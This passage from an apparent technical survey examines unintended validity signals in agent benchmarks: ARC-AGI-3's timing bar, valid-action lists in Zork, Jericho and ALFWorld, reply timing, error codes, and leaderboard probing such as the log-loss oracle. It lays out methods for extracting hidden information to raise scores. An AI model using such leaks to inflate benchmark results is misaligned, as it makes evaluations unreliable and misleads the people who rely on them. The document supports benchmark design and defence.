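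Small differences in the number of levels completed, such as a one-level gap between third and fourth place, could easily be luck, because each official result seems to come from a single run. In Rudakov and colleagues' five runs of lp85, the program always completed the first four levels but reached the end only once.

StochasticGoose completed two of the three private games. Given the number of levels in each game, it must have completed only one or two levels of the third. It either finished a game by searching or stopped near the beginning, so its total depended heavily on how many games random search could beat.

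The efficiency ranking was the better guide to later developments. Tufa Labs replaced StochasticGoose with The Duck, a small language model that plays by writing and running Python, and ARC Prize (2026) gave it first place in the first milestone prize of the following year's competition. Larger models had improved even more by then. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games of the full benchmark when it played alone and 85.1% when it used the paper's agent software. GPT-4.1's poor showing in the preview is therefore weak evidence about current language models.

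### What the agents leave out

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both winning agents explored as much as they could so that they might find a winning combination by chance. StochasticGoose has no representation of a goal. Its network may respond to the look of a button, but it doesn't keep track of objects or predict what a button will do. Smit noted that the agent doesn't encode the idea of a maze. Rudakov and colleagues' program divides the picture into patches, but it doesn't track a patch as the same object from one frame to the next. Its map records which action led from one state to another, but contains no general rule that applies to unvisited states. Blind Squirrel came closest to representing a goal, with its estimate of distance.

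Onoda and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much these omissions matter. They ran StochasticGoose and a simplified version of Rudakov and colleagues' explorer on 20 public games of the full benchmark, with ten runs per game and 1,000 actions per run. They also improved the explorer by letting a world model choose which untested action to try, a combination of learning and mapping that Rudakov and colleagues had suggested. In a final version, they replaced the world model with a copy of the game, so the explorer knew exactly what each action would do.

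The last column below gives Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), the official score of the full benchmark. It runs from 0 to 100 and penalises extra actions more heavily than the preview score did.

| Agent | Runs completing level 1 | Runs completing level 2 | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 8.5% | 0% | 0.03 |
| StochasticGoose | 17.5% | 0% | 0.02 |
| State-graph explorer | 30% | 7% | 0.17 |
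| Explorer with a learned world model | 46% | 10.5% | 0.52 |
| Explorer with perfect predictions | 61% | 30% | 1.44 |

StochasticGoose completed the first level twice as often as random play, but its RHAE was no better. The test was somewhat unfair to it because Smit had designed the agent to start acting usefully after about 1,000 actions, when each of these runs ended. The designers had also changed the games since the preview, including how the timing bar moved.

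The explorer in the bottom row has the next frame for every action it considers, so it can identify which actions will change anything. It has all the information that StochasticGoose tries to learn, and much more. Yet it scored 1.44 out of 100 and never completed a level in four of the 20 games. It used its predictions to look for unfamiliar frames because it could not tell which frames were closer to a win. Predicting what would change left most of the problem unsolved, at least for this explorer and this number of actions.

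### How much of this was due to the bar?

No published ablation isolates the bar's contribution to the preview results. Rudakov and colleagues added segmentation, a preference for untested actions, and the map, but never compared versions with and without the bar in their input. StochasticGoose used the whole frame as its input, so its score doesn't separate the bar's contribution from that of the rest of the frame.

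One of Onoda and colleagues' tests comes fairly close to showing what StochasticGoose gained from a bar that stood still after a failed action. When their improved explorer judges how unfamiliar a frame is, it ignores any part of the picture that will change in the same way whatever the agent does, such as a step counter. When they removed this feature, the agent still completed the first level in 47.2% of runs, and its RHAE went from 0.46 to 0.51, a difference well within the noise. But the explorer continued to mask status bars on its map, and the test used the redesigned games, so it shows only that one way of ignoring a counter made little difference to one agent.

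The best indirect evidence comes from Rudakov and colleagues' program, which masked the bar. After they fixed the error, it scored a median of 16 private levels, against 18 for StochasticGoose. The programs differ in too many ways for this gap to measure the bar's value.

Masking hides the bar but doesn't change which clicks use steps. If rejected clicks used none, Rudakov and colleagues' program benefited from being able to test clicks without using steps, just as StochasticGoose did. In that case, the program's results don't show how many levels it would have completed if every failed click had brought the restart closer.

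## Valid-action signals in text games and NetHack

Researchers have compared text-adventure agents with and without a validity signal since 2018. In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "open mailbox" and reads the result. The game accepts only some commands, and the player has to find out which.

Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, estimate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. The game's parser, which interprets what the player types, might recognize 100 million of them, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Someone typing four words at random would need about 2.4 billion attempts to find one of those hundred, compared with 114 clicks in the click game described earlier.

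People need far fewer attempts because they can read and already know that mailboxes open and houses can't be picked up. Researchers use text games largely to test this kind of knowledge, so a signal that replaces it can easily leak answers.

### Learning from refusals in Zork

The text game Zork I replies to many bad commands with messages such as "you cannot take that". The software also sets a flag when the parser can't interpret a command. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) combined the messages and the flag into a single signal, 1 after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and trained an agent on it. They wanted to help reinforcement learning agents handle hundreds of possible commands, most of them useless at any given moment, and they treated the signal as a legitimate source of information.

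The agent has two networks. One estimates how much reward each command will eventually lead to, and the other predicts from the text whether the game will refuse it. On each turn, the agent drops every command for which

predicted refusal − margin of error > ℓ

where ℓ is a threshold that Zahavy and colleagues set at 0.6. The margin is wide for a command that the agent has rarely tried in similar situations, so one or two refusals don't rule it out. Among the remaining commands, the agent usually picks the one with the highest estimated reward. As *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) points out, a refusal removes a command from the set without changing its estimated reward. StochasticGoose learned a similar prediction from pictures, but it had nothing like the reward network.

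The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the refusal signal averages at most ℓ for valid commands and at least u for invalid ones, with u greater than ℓ, and suppose it depends linearly on the features that the agent extracts from the text. Then, with a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, the agent never drops a valid command. With enough experience it also learns the correct reward estimates for the valid commands, and in any one situation it tries each invalid command at most

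4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1

times, where β controls the width of the margin. If the game refuses invalid commands every time, u is 1. With the threshold of 0.6 and the β of 0.5 that Zahavy and colleagues used, the limit is 13 tries. When the signal is noisy, β has to grow slowly as the agent plays, and so does the limit.

In practice the features come from a neural network, so the linear relation is only approximate. The guarantee also assumes that the game never rejects a command required by the best strategy.

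Zahavy and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary one that had no elimination network. In a short quest that takes six commands to finish, both agents chose among nine basic commands and a few hundred "take" commands. With 200 "take" commands, both solved the quest well. With 300 and a limit of 100 steps, the agent that eliminated commands learned considerably faster, but this advantage disappeared when the limit rose to 200 steps. In a longer quest with 215 commands, the agent that eliminated commands clearly beat the ordinary one and did nearly as well as an agent whose options the researchers had cut by hand to 35.

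The full game was much harder. The agent scored 39 of 350 points with a set of 131 commands and 16 with a set of 1,227. Doubling the training raised the score to 44 with the smaller set but did not change it with the larger one. Both versions learned from refusals, so this signal did not make up for the larger number of commands. However, the 131 commands came from a tutorial for solving the game, so they gave the agent a strong hint about what to do.

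An unreliable signal can still help. In a simple maze with 40 movement actions, Zahavy and colleagues gradually raised the signal's error rate to 40%. Eliminating actions kept helping until the signal was almost random.

### NetHack's turn counter

Zahavy and colleagues also considered subtracting a little from the reward each time the game refused a command. They decided against it because such penalties are hard to tune and the agent still has to try the bad commands. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) does use a penalty, based on a counter that behaves much like the preview's timing bar.

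NetHack is a dungeon game with more than 50 levels, which the program generates anew for each game. The game counts turns, but the count doesn't increase when the agent walks into a wall or navigates a menu, because these actions take no game time. The environment shows the agent this count and also deducts 0.001 from its reward whenever an action fails to increase it, so the agent receives the same information in two forms.

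The penalty for wasted steps is tiny. In one task, an agent earns 100 points for reaching a staircase within 1,000 steps, and it would lose only one point if it wasted all of them. The penalty might discourage an agent from pushing against a wall forever, but it is unlikely to affect the result much otherwise.

The counter is an imperfect signal of whether an action is valid. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) notes that agents can navigate menus without advancing it, and some of those menu choices are necessary steps in using an item. NetHack also has a command for resting one move, which uses a turn. An agent that avoided every action that didn't advance the counter would lose some useful actions and keep at least one that rarely achieves anything.

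Other researchers use the counter to stop stalled runs. *Syllabus* (2024) describes a training setup that ends the game if the counter hasn't moved for 150 of the agent's steps, on the grounds that the agent is probably stuck in a menu or doing something meaningless.

None of this shows how much the counter helps, because Küttler and colleagues applied the penalty in every task and there is no version without it to compare. The counter probably gives the agent a little extra information at most. The environment offers 93 actions, far fewer than the commands a player can type in Zork. The levels are also new each time, so an agent can't memorise a sequence of valid moves that leads to the goal.

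### Jericho's list of valid commands

In Zork and NetHack, the agent learns that an action was invalid only after trying it. Hausknecht and colleagues went further with Jericho, their software for running human-written text adventures. It can give an agent a list of valid commands before each move. To produce the list, Jericho does the following:

1. It saves the game.
2. It takes a command template, such as "put _ in _", and fills the blanks with the names of nearby objects.
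3. It enters the command and checks whether the game's object tree has changed. The tree records where everything is, including what each container holds and what the player is carrying.
4. If the tree has changed, Jericho adds the command to the list.
5. It restores the saved game and tries the next combination.

Zork I has 237 command templates. With ten objects nearby, Jericho may have to test as many as 23,700 commands to produce the list of valid actions for one state. The agent gets the results without spending a move. At the start of Zork I, one agent received a list of four actions, which were to open the mailbox or go west, north or south.

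Jericho defines "valid" more narrowly than this section has so far, because it leaves out commands that the game accepts but that change nothing, such as looking around. This is close to Smit's description of the preview bar, which apparently moved only when an action changed the game. Jericho also misses commands whose only effect is one of the few changes that games store outside the object tree.

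Hausknecht and colleagues tested four agents on 32 games. They call the list of valid actions a handicap, as in golf, and ask other researchers to report any use of it.

| Agent | Use of the list | Average share of available points | Zork I score (out of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 11 common commands | None | 1.8% | 0 |
| NAIL, a set of hand-written rules | None | 4.9% | 10.3 |
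| TDQN, which composes commands from templates | In training | 6.1% | 9.9 |
| DRRN, which picks a command from the list | At every step | 10.7% | 32.6 |

DRRN scored 10.7% with the list and NAIL scored 4.9% without it, but the gap can't be credited to the list alone, because DRRN practised each game for 1.6 million steps while NAIL played each game once. DRRN and TDQN make a fairer comparison, since both trained on each game separately and both used the list in some way. Choosing from the list, as DRRN did, evidently worked better on most games than composing commands, as TDQN did. TDQN scored higher on a few games, such as Omniquest, where many of the valid commands come from the same template.

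The scoring also resembled the preview in that, for the two trained agents, only valid commands counted towards the limit of 100 steps per game. Hausknecht and colleagues explain that agents that often produced invalid commands would otherwise never get far from the start. They therefore deliberately let these agents try invalid commands without using up steps, and documented this choice.

### Playing without being able to read

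DRRN reads both the description of its surroundings and the commands on its list. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether it needs to understand any English to score well. They replaced every description and command with a random string of numbers. The same text always produced the same numbers, but changing one word produced completely different ones. The agent could therefore recognise a situation it had seen before, but it could not tell that it was in a living room, or that two commands both involved a rug.

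They trained this agent and the ordinary DRRN on 12 Jericho games, with three runs each, and gave both the valid-action list. At the end of training, the ordinary DRRN, which could read, averaged 21% of the available points, and the agent that couldn't read averaged 25%. The agent that couldn't read did worse only on Zork I, where it scored 35.5 against 39.4.

The version with random numbers in place of language got most of its lead from one game, Pentari, where it scored 51.9 out of 70 against 26.5 for the version with language. On the other 11 games, the difference averaged about half a percentage point. The random numbers therefore weren't a clear improvement, but there is no sign that removing the language hurt performance.

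A third version, which could read its commands but received only the name of its location instead of a full description, averaged 12%. Knowing exactly which situation it was in apparently helped the agent more than understanding the words, since it could then memorise which listed option had led to points, much as the state-graph programs did in the preview.

Yao and colleagues blame the combination of the valid-action list and repeated training on the same game. The list leaves few enough choices to memorise, and repetition gives the agent time to memorise them. Their experiment can't separate the two effects because every version had both the list and the repetition. The blindfolded agent could hardly have played without the list because it couldn't compose commands.

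To test transfer, they froze what each agent had learned about language in Zork I, then briefly trained the rest of the agent on Zork III. The blindfolded agent scored about 0.3 out of 7, no better than starting from scratch, and the ordinary DRRN scored even lower. A version with extra training to connect commands with their effects scored about 1. Understanding the text began to matter once the agent could no longer rely on what it had memorised from repetition.

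Yao and colleagues recommended that researchers drop the valid-action list or test agents on unseen games. In the same year, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) rebuilt Jericho's list for its own benchmark but focused its evaluation on agents that did not use it. Many other papers have kept the list. In *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025), the language model chooses from the list by number, and the prompt in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that any command outside the list will fail.

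### Language models with and without a list

A language model can compose its own commands, so researchers can remove the list of valid actions and leave everything else the same. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. The prompt still explains the command format. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with cooking games from the TextWorld system. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) trains a model on tic-tac-toe either with or without a list of legal moves.

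| Source | Model and measure | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, tasks completed in one attempt | 0.02% | 11.5% |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts | 1.1% | 56.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, TextWorld score | 18% | 39% |
| *LLMs are Greedy Agents* | Tic-tac-toe, average return after training | 0.45 | 0.75 |

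Surprisingly, the model's tic-tac-toe score dropped sharply without the list of legal moves, even though these are just the empty squares on the board. A list that adds no information can evidently still help a solver by reducing the work of finding the legal moves.

Something similar seems to have happened in ALFWorld. Without the list, 98% of the untrained model's turns produced no action, because the command was badly worded or impossible at that moment. Even with the list, 63% of its turns failed.

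Che and colleagues then trained the model further with rewards decided by a coin flip, which contained no information about the game. After this training, the model completed 74% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts without the list and 87% with it, a gap of 13 percentage points, down from 55. The model also spent far less time repeating itself, so the list had probably helped partly by keeping a weak model from getting stuck. On single attempts, the list still raised the trained model's success rate from 14% to 30%.

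In TextWorld, much of the benefit seems to come from knowing how to word commands. When Cui and colleagues gave the model only the general forms of the commands, which a player can get by typing "help", it scored 32%, achieving two thirds of the improvement that came with the full list. This estimate is rough because there were only ten games and because the model scored lower, at 28%, with two other prompts that added the rules of the game to the command forms.

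Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with and without the list of valid commands in four text environments. The list helped greatly in ALFWorld and in a simplified version of TextWorld, made little difference in TextWorld itself, and lowered the score in ScienceWorld, a set of school science tasks. Some valid commands in ScienceWorld look harmless but make the task impossible to complete. Objects there also combine in so many ways that the list can grow to thousands of commands, most of them pointless, which makes it little help in choosing one.

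The strongest models no longer need a list of valid actions in the easier games. Cui and colleagues report that several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, completed all 12 of their ALFWorld tasks without one. On Jericho, GPT-6 Astra reached 25% of the available points in 100 steps and 67% in 500, also without a list, although it partly relied on walkthroughs it remembered. In an earlier analysis of strong reasoning models on Jericho, only about 7% of commands produced a parser error. A list would therefore prevent relatively few mistakes by such models, though it might still show them commands they hadn't considered.

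### A list that describes the room

Yao and colleagues noticed that a list of valid commands can also reveal the state of the game. If "unlock box" is valid, there must be a locked box. In ALFWorld, the command "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list only when the player is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is there.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found that a script could solve all 134 unseen ALFWorld games by using the list of valid commands, without reading any descriptions. The script visits cupboards and shelves in a fixed order, starting with the places where the target object most often appeared in the training games. At each stop, it checks the list for a command to take the object. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90%.

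They then added false "take" commands for the target to the list at every location. The script's success fell to 19%, while a version that read the descriptions and ignored the list still solved every game.

A trained language model, GiGPO-7B, turned out to use both sources:

| What the model received | Unseen games solved |
|---|---|
| Descriptions and the true list | 91.8% |
| Blank descriptions and the true list | 74.6% |
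| Descriptions and the list with false commands | 83.6% |
| Blank descriptions and the list with false commands | 23.9% |

The false commands alone lead to a loss of 8 percentage points, but when the descriptions are also blank, the loss from the same change is 51 points. Each source can largely replace the other, so changing one at a time hides how much the model can do with either and could make the list seem unimportant. Some of the loss may arise because the model was never trained on games altered in this way.

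The model made much less use of refusals. ALFWorld answers every failed command with "Nothing happens.", which is about as uninformative as a bar that stays still. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with this reply, the model rarely changed its next action. They also made 30% of its actions on objects fail, and it retried the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still completed 87% of the games because it noticed the failure later, when the next command it needed was missing from the list. This took an average of 7.4 extra steps per game.

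ALFWorld's list of admissible actions is still in use. For example, the prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) includes it at every step.

### From lists to the timing bar

Che and colleagues changed only the list within a single model, so their comparisons show cause and effect. The ARC-AGI-3 preview can't show the effect of the bar, because its programs differed in many respects and all played with the same bar.

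The size of the list's effect can't be used to estimate the bar's, because a list provides much more information. It covers every command before the solver acts, whereas the bar showed the result of a single click after it was made. In the earlier example with four buttons, a list would have identified all 36 live cells immediately, while a solver watching the bar would still have needed up to 441 clicks to find them. The bar also contained no words, so it couldn't reveal what the buttons were for.

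Zork's refusals are a closer match because they also come after the attempt. Learning from them helped most when the agent had many useless commands and few steps to try them in. This fits the earlier calculation that a validity signal should save far more in click games than in ls20.

Chen and Chen's results also suggest that removing one source of information may achieve little while another remains. In the preview, the rest of the picture usually changed after a successful click too, so a designer who fixed only the bar might have left most of the information available.

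## Response time, error codes, animations and scores as signals

Response time can be a validity signal even if a designer corrects the timing bar and makes the picture look the same after every action that has no visible effect. A game that first checks whether a click has hit anything can reject a miss almost at once, but after a hit it has to update the objects, check for a win and draw a new frame. If hits take longer on average, the delay helps distinguish them from misses, even when the replies are otherwise identical.

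### Telling two average times apart

The difference in time is usually much smaller than the random variation around it. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, write the time between a request and its reply as

R = t + b + J

where t is the average time the server spends on the request, b is the average time the messages spend travelling, and J is jitter, the random variation in both. Travel time doesn't depend on what the server has to do, so only t differs between a valid action and an invalid one. When the jitter is larger than that difference, a single timing reveals very little.

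Repeating the action solves this but takes more attempts. The average of n independent timings has 1/√n as much noise as a single timing. Suppose an invalid action takes 20 ms on average and a valid one 22 ms, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 ms, and the solver already knows both averages. It repeats the same action n times and classes it as valid if the mean time is above 21 ms.

The mean has a standard deviation of 10/√n ms. A normal distribution has 5% of its values more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and another 5% equally far below. For an error rate of 5% either way, the 1 ms between each average and the cut-off must therefore equal 1.645 × 10/√n, which gives n ≈ 271. If Δ is the gap between the averages and σ is the noise,

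n = (2 × 1.645 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 10.8 × (σ/Δ)²

The last column below assumes ten replies a second, which is ARC Prize's limit for games played online.

| Gap between averages | Noise | Repeats for one action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 10 ms | 271 | 27 seconds |
| 2 ms | 20 ms | 1,082 | 1.8 minutes |
| 0.2 ms | 10 ms | 27,060 | 45 minutes |
| 0.2 ms | 0.2 ms | 11 | 1 second |

A solver can roughly halve these numbers by checking the evidence after each timing and stopping once it is strong enough. The average for the first row would then be about 133 timings.

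Reply time is still a much weaker signal than the bar. If valid and invalid actions are equally likely, one timing in the first row carries about 0.007 bits, whereas a bar that moves only for valid actions gives a full bit. In the earlier click game, the solver surveyed the frame with 441 clicks. Timing each of those positions 271 times would take about 119,500 clicks, more than the preview's limit of 96,000. Besides the four positions that hit a button, about 22 of the 437 that don't would appear to by chance. A solver that could divide the picture into 12 shapes and time each one would need only 3,252 clicks.

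A valid action can also change the game, which the formula leaves out. The second timing may then measure something different from the first, so the solver has to find a way back to the same state. With the switch that opens a door on the third press, a solver planning to time 271 presses would open the door long before the timings revealed anything. Timing is most useful when an effect stays hidden however often the solver repeats the action, which is probably uncommon.

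### Timing attacks on other software

The idea comes from cryptography. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. In the simplest version, the computer works through the key one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication for every 1. The time this multiplication takes depends on the message, so an attacker who knows the message can predict it.

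The attacker guesses the next bit of the key and subtracts the time implied by that guess from each measurement. A correct guess removes a real source of variation, so the remaining times are less spread out, while a wrong guess makes them more spread out. After a wrong guess, later subtractions also stop making sense, so the attacker can notice the mistake.

Kocher treated this as a signal detection problem. On a PC of the time, the length of a single multiplication varied by about 12 microseconds, while that of the whole calculation varied by about 235. Kocher estimated that 250 timings would be enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one 84% of the time, and in tests the success rate was 88.5%. The number of timings needed grows roughly with the square of the noise, as in the formula above. If 1,000 timings are enough with noise of 10 ms, a random delay with a standard deviation of one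 second raises the number to about 10 million. Kocher also warned that the obvious remedy, making every reply take equally long, is hard in practice.

In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh used reply times to extract a 1,024-bit key from a web server in another building on their campus, with three routers in between. For some years, many people had assumed that the other processes running on ordinary web servers protected them from timing attacks. The extraction took about a million queries and two hours. It searched for one of the key's two secret prime factors, one bit at a time, by comparing the reply times for two chosen numbers. A large difference meant that the factor lay between them. When a difference was too small to be clear, Brumley and Boneh added up the times for a run of neighbouring numbers.

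In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009) later made much finer measurements, using filters they designed to reduce the effect of jitter. They could measure events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the Internet and 100 nanoseconds on a local network. The 2 ms gap in the example is at least 20 times the differences they could detect across the Internet.

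Van Goethem and colleagues removed the effect of network jitter by putting two requests into one packet, so that both reached the server together, and comparing only the order of the replies. With about 40,000 pairs they could detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds, compared with 10 microseconds for ordinary timing over the Internet. This method would be awkward in a turn-based game, because each action has to wait for the reply to the last one. A solver would need two copies of the game in the same state and a server that could handle both at once.

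Researchers recently measured the same kind of signal in language-model services. Many providers cache part of the work they do on a prompt, so a later prompt that starts the same way gets a faster reply. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 250 reply times for prompts that should have benefited from caching with 250 for prompts that could not. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of those eight, one customer's prompt could speed up another's, so a fast reply could reveal that someone else had recently sent similar text. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

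In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated this kind of test on a gateway, a service that forwards requests from many customers under a single account. Customers shared saved work at all three providers tested, but timing revealed this at only one. At the other two, the evidence came from a field in the reply that stated how many tokens the provider had reused. At Groq, one of these two, the timings were inconclusive, but the field showed sharing in every test that should have produced it.

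Benchmark designers should check the explicit parts of a reply before its timing. In one direct test of Groq, Fahey found that replies that reused earlier work were unexpectedly slower on average than replies that didn't, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. A solver therefore can't assume that a quick reply means a rejected action, and has to time some actions whose validity it already knows.

### Which solvers have a clock

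Any program that can read a clock can measure how long a reply takes. All three leading programs in the ARC-AGI-3 preview could have done this, but their published descriptions mention only the frames. The concern about reply times in game benchmarks is therefore based on other kinds of software.

A plain chat model cannot measure the delay, because it receives only text, with no record of when it arrived. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that language-model agents by default ignore the time that passes between messages. Even with explicit times, the models' decisions about using tools didn't match what people preferred. A model that can run code can easily use it to record the times and do the statistics. The Foundation doesn't give models any tools in its official ARC-AGI-3 tests, which removes the most obvious way to measure the delay. People playing through a screen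 would notice a long pause but not a difference of 2 ms.

Entrants in the Kaggle competition submit code, so their agents can time responses. But the example's 2 ms gap between two kinds of turn is far too large for these games. ARC Prize states that its engine produces about 2,000 frames a second when run locally, or one every 0.5 ms, so a whole turn takes less time than the supposed gap. In the sample click game, the only additional work after a hit is removing the shape and checking for a win.

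The noise is also likely to be much smaller when the game and the agent run on the same machine. The number of repeats needed depends on the ratio of noise to gap, and 11 would be enough if the two were equal. ARC Prize gives only an average speed for the engine, so it is unclear which row of the table a real game belongs in.

### The rest of an ARC-AGI-3 reply

Most solvers don't need to measure anything, because the reply contains several explicit signals besides the picture, most of which ARC Prize included on purpose.

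The list of available actions is the clearest example of a signal that reveals task structure. ARC Prize tells developers that agents may use the list to narrow their choices, and the version for people highlights the same actions on screen. The list covers seven numbered actions, so it can carry at most seven bits. It leaves out click positions, which accounted for about 294 bits in the earlier example with four buttons, so the designers withheld far more information than they gave.

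The list can also change from one turn to the next. If a key became available only when the player stood beside a certain object, its appearance in the list would show that the object mattered. ALFWorld's list similarly revealed what was in cupboards, but it used words, while ARC-AGI-3's list has only numbers.

**Error codes.** Three error codes that ARC Prize documents reveal almost nothing about a game. Once a game is over, the server accepts only RESET and answers anything else with a "400 Bad Request" error. The solver should already know that the game is over, because each reply has a field that gives the game's state as unfinished, won or over. A 500 error means a problem on the server, and a 429 error means the solver is sending requests too quickly.

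That field is more useful than the error. If it changes to "over", the solver's last action ended the game. The value doesn't show why, because ARC Prize uses the same one for running out of actions and for losing in some other way. If the timing bar showed plenty of steps left, the action itself was probably fatal, and the solver can avoid it the next time it reaches that state.

When a click misses, the sample game returns an ordinary frame, not an error code. Error codes would be a serious problem if the server also used them to reject clicks on dead cells, because they would be a perfectly reliable signal of whether a click is valid. The rejected clicks might not even count as actions, since ARC Prize counts only inputs that affect the state of the game.

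The number of frames in a reply indicates how long an animation lasted. To show movement, a game delays the end of the turn, and the engine keeps running the game's code until the turn is complete. A reply can therefore contain one frame or several.

The number of frames in a reply can expose an action that a comparison of final pictures would miss. If a ball rolls to a wall and bounces back to where it started, the last frame matches the one before the action, so a program that looks only at last frames would record a no-op. But the reply might contain nine frames, and a program that counted them would detect that something had happened. If the ball rolled out of view, the count might also indicate how far away the hidden wall was.

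The designers meant players to see these animations, and anyone watching the screen would notice the ball. The frame count is a by-product, but it is hard to call it an unfair cue when the frames themselves show more. It doesn't reliably indicate that a move was valid, because a game may also animate a rejected move, for example by making a blocked player shake.

Some games have an undo key that returns the game to its previous state so players can correct mistakes. It can also test whether the game recorded an earlier action. Suppose a player pushes a block to the right, then presses a switch that has no visible effect. If the game recorded the switch press, pressing undo cancels it and the picture stays the same. If the game ignored the switch press, undo cancels the push instead and the block moves back.

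This works only if the game records accepted actions and leaves out rejected ones. If it saves its state before every input, undo reverses the last input whether or not the game accepted it, and the picture stays the same either way. *ARC-AGI-3* says only that undo reverts to the previous state, which fits either design. The test also uses up an action, since an undo that changes the game is an input that affects its state.

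**Level completion.** Each reply includes the number of levels completed, which is a deliberate signal and the only direct evidence of the goal. For a random player with a 1 in 355 chance of finishing the first level of ls20, completing it gives about 8.5 bits of information, while failing gives about 0.004. But the count rises only after the final action, and the solver can't tell which of its earlier actions were necessary.

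A solver could test which actions were needed if it could replay the level. After succeeding with a sequence of 20 actions, it could repeat the sequence 20 times, leaving out a different action each time. ARC Prize allows this outside competition mode, where two resets in a row restart the whole game. In competition mode, a reset restarts only the current level, so a solver can't return to a level it has finished.

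**Resets in a deterministic game.** The same method still works on a level the solver hasn't finished. If a game is deterministic, a reset followed by the same actions always leads to the same state. The solver can then change only one action and attribute any difference to that change. It can also use resets to time the same action from the same state repeatedly.

ARC Prize allowed this on purpose. The people whose play set the human baseline could also reset the current level at any time, and some did so after finding a solution, to carry it out more efficiently. Determinism also helps the designers, who replay recorded games to check that the engine still gives the same results.

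A solver can succeed on the public games without feedback. The Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recordings of people playing, so it never needs to read the screen. The Foundation built it to show why scores on the public games are not evidence of progress. Keeping the other games private is enough to defeat this program, but a solver can still experiment within its own run.

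Those experiments can take many moves, because the solver has to retrace its steps after every reset. To test ten actions in a state that is 20 moves from the start, it needs 210 moves, plus the resets. With undo, it needs 20 moves to reach the state, ten actions and ten undos, for a total of 40. ARC Prize's definition of an action seems to include RESET, which affects the state of the game, but the documentation doesn't settle whether a reset counts as an action.

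A designer can also make resets less informative. The sample click game's code places its shapes at random whenever a level starts, so a solver that resets the level should find a different board.

### What a score reveals about a hidden answer

A solver can learn more from a precise score than whether it succeeded. For each completed level, RHAE divides the human baseline by the solver's action count and squares the result. If a solver completes a level in 40 actions and sees a score of 6.25%, the square root is 25%, so the baseline must be 10 actions. The solver now knows that a much shorter solution exists, and if it plays the level again, it can ignore plans far longer than 10 actions.

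ARC Prize prevents this in competition mode, where a solver can't retrieve its scores while playing and can start each game only once. For local games, by contrast, the accompanying data file can include the average number of actions on each level.

In the Kaggle competition, the people who build the solver still see a score on a leaderboard after each submitted agent plays the hidden games. If there were 55 games with six levels each, completing one more first level as efficiently as the human baseline would add 1/21 of the credit for that game, or about 0.09 percentage points to the total. A leaderboard with two decimal places would show the difference. An entrant could change one part of the agent, resubmit it and learn whether the change had helped in games that entrants aren't supposed to know anything about.

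*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes how Jacob Whitehill reached a perfect score in the first stage of a cancer-screening competition with fixed answers, without training a model to do the task. The method relied on log loss, a common way of scoring predictions. The score is the average of −ln q over all items, where q is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer, and lower scores are better.

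Suppose there are four items, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. An entrant who knows nothing about the labels submits a 0.5 probability of label 1 for every item and scores 0.693. The entrant then raises the first probability to 0.9 and submits again.

- If the label is 1, the loss on that item falls from 0.693 to 0.105, and the score improves to 0.546.
- If the label is 0, the loss on that item rises to 2.303, and the score worsens to 1.096.

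The entrant now knows the first label for certain, even though the prediction was a guess, because a bad score is as informative as a good one.

One submission can also reveal several labels if the entrant chooses predictions so that every combination of those labels produces a different score. Suppose there are four items, and the entrant predicts probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982 for the first three and 0.5 for the last. The total loss is 8.151 if the first three labels are all 0. It falls by 1 if the first label is 1, by 2 if the second is, and by 4 if the third is. If the leaderboard shows an average of 0.788, the total is 3.151, which is 5 lower. Since 5 can only be 1 + 4, the first and third labels are 1 and the second is 0. How many labels an entrant can recover at once depends on the precision of the predictions and of the score.

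Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had proposed a defence two years earlier in *The Ladder*. Their leaderboard keeps each entrant's best score and compares every new submission with it. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score.

In a realistic test with 10,000 labels, changing one prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 would improve the average by about 0.00006 or worsen it by about 0.00016. A leaderboard with five decimal places would reveal the label. With a margin of 0.01, the Ladder would repeat the earlier score in both cases, and the entrant would learn nothing about that label. An entrant who started with 0.5 for every label would need to make more than 170 such changes at once, all of them correct, to see the score improve.

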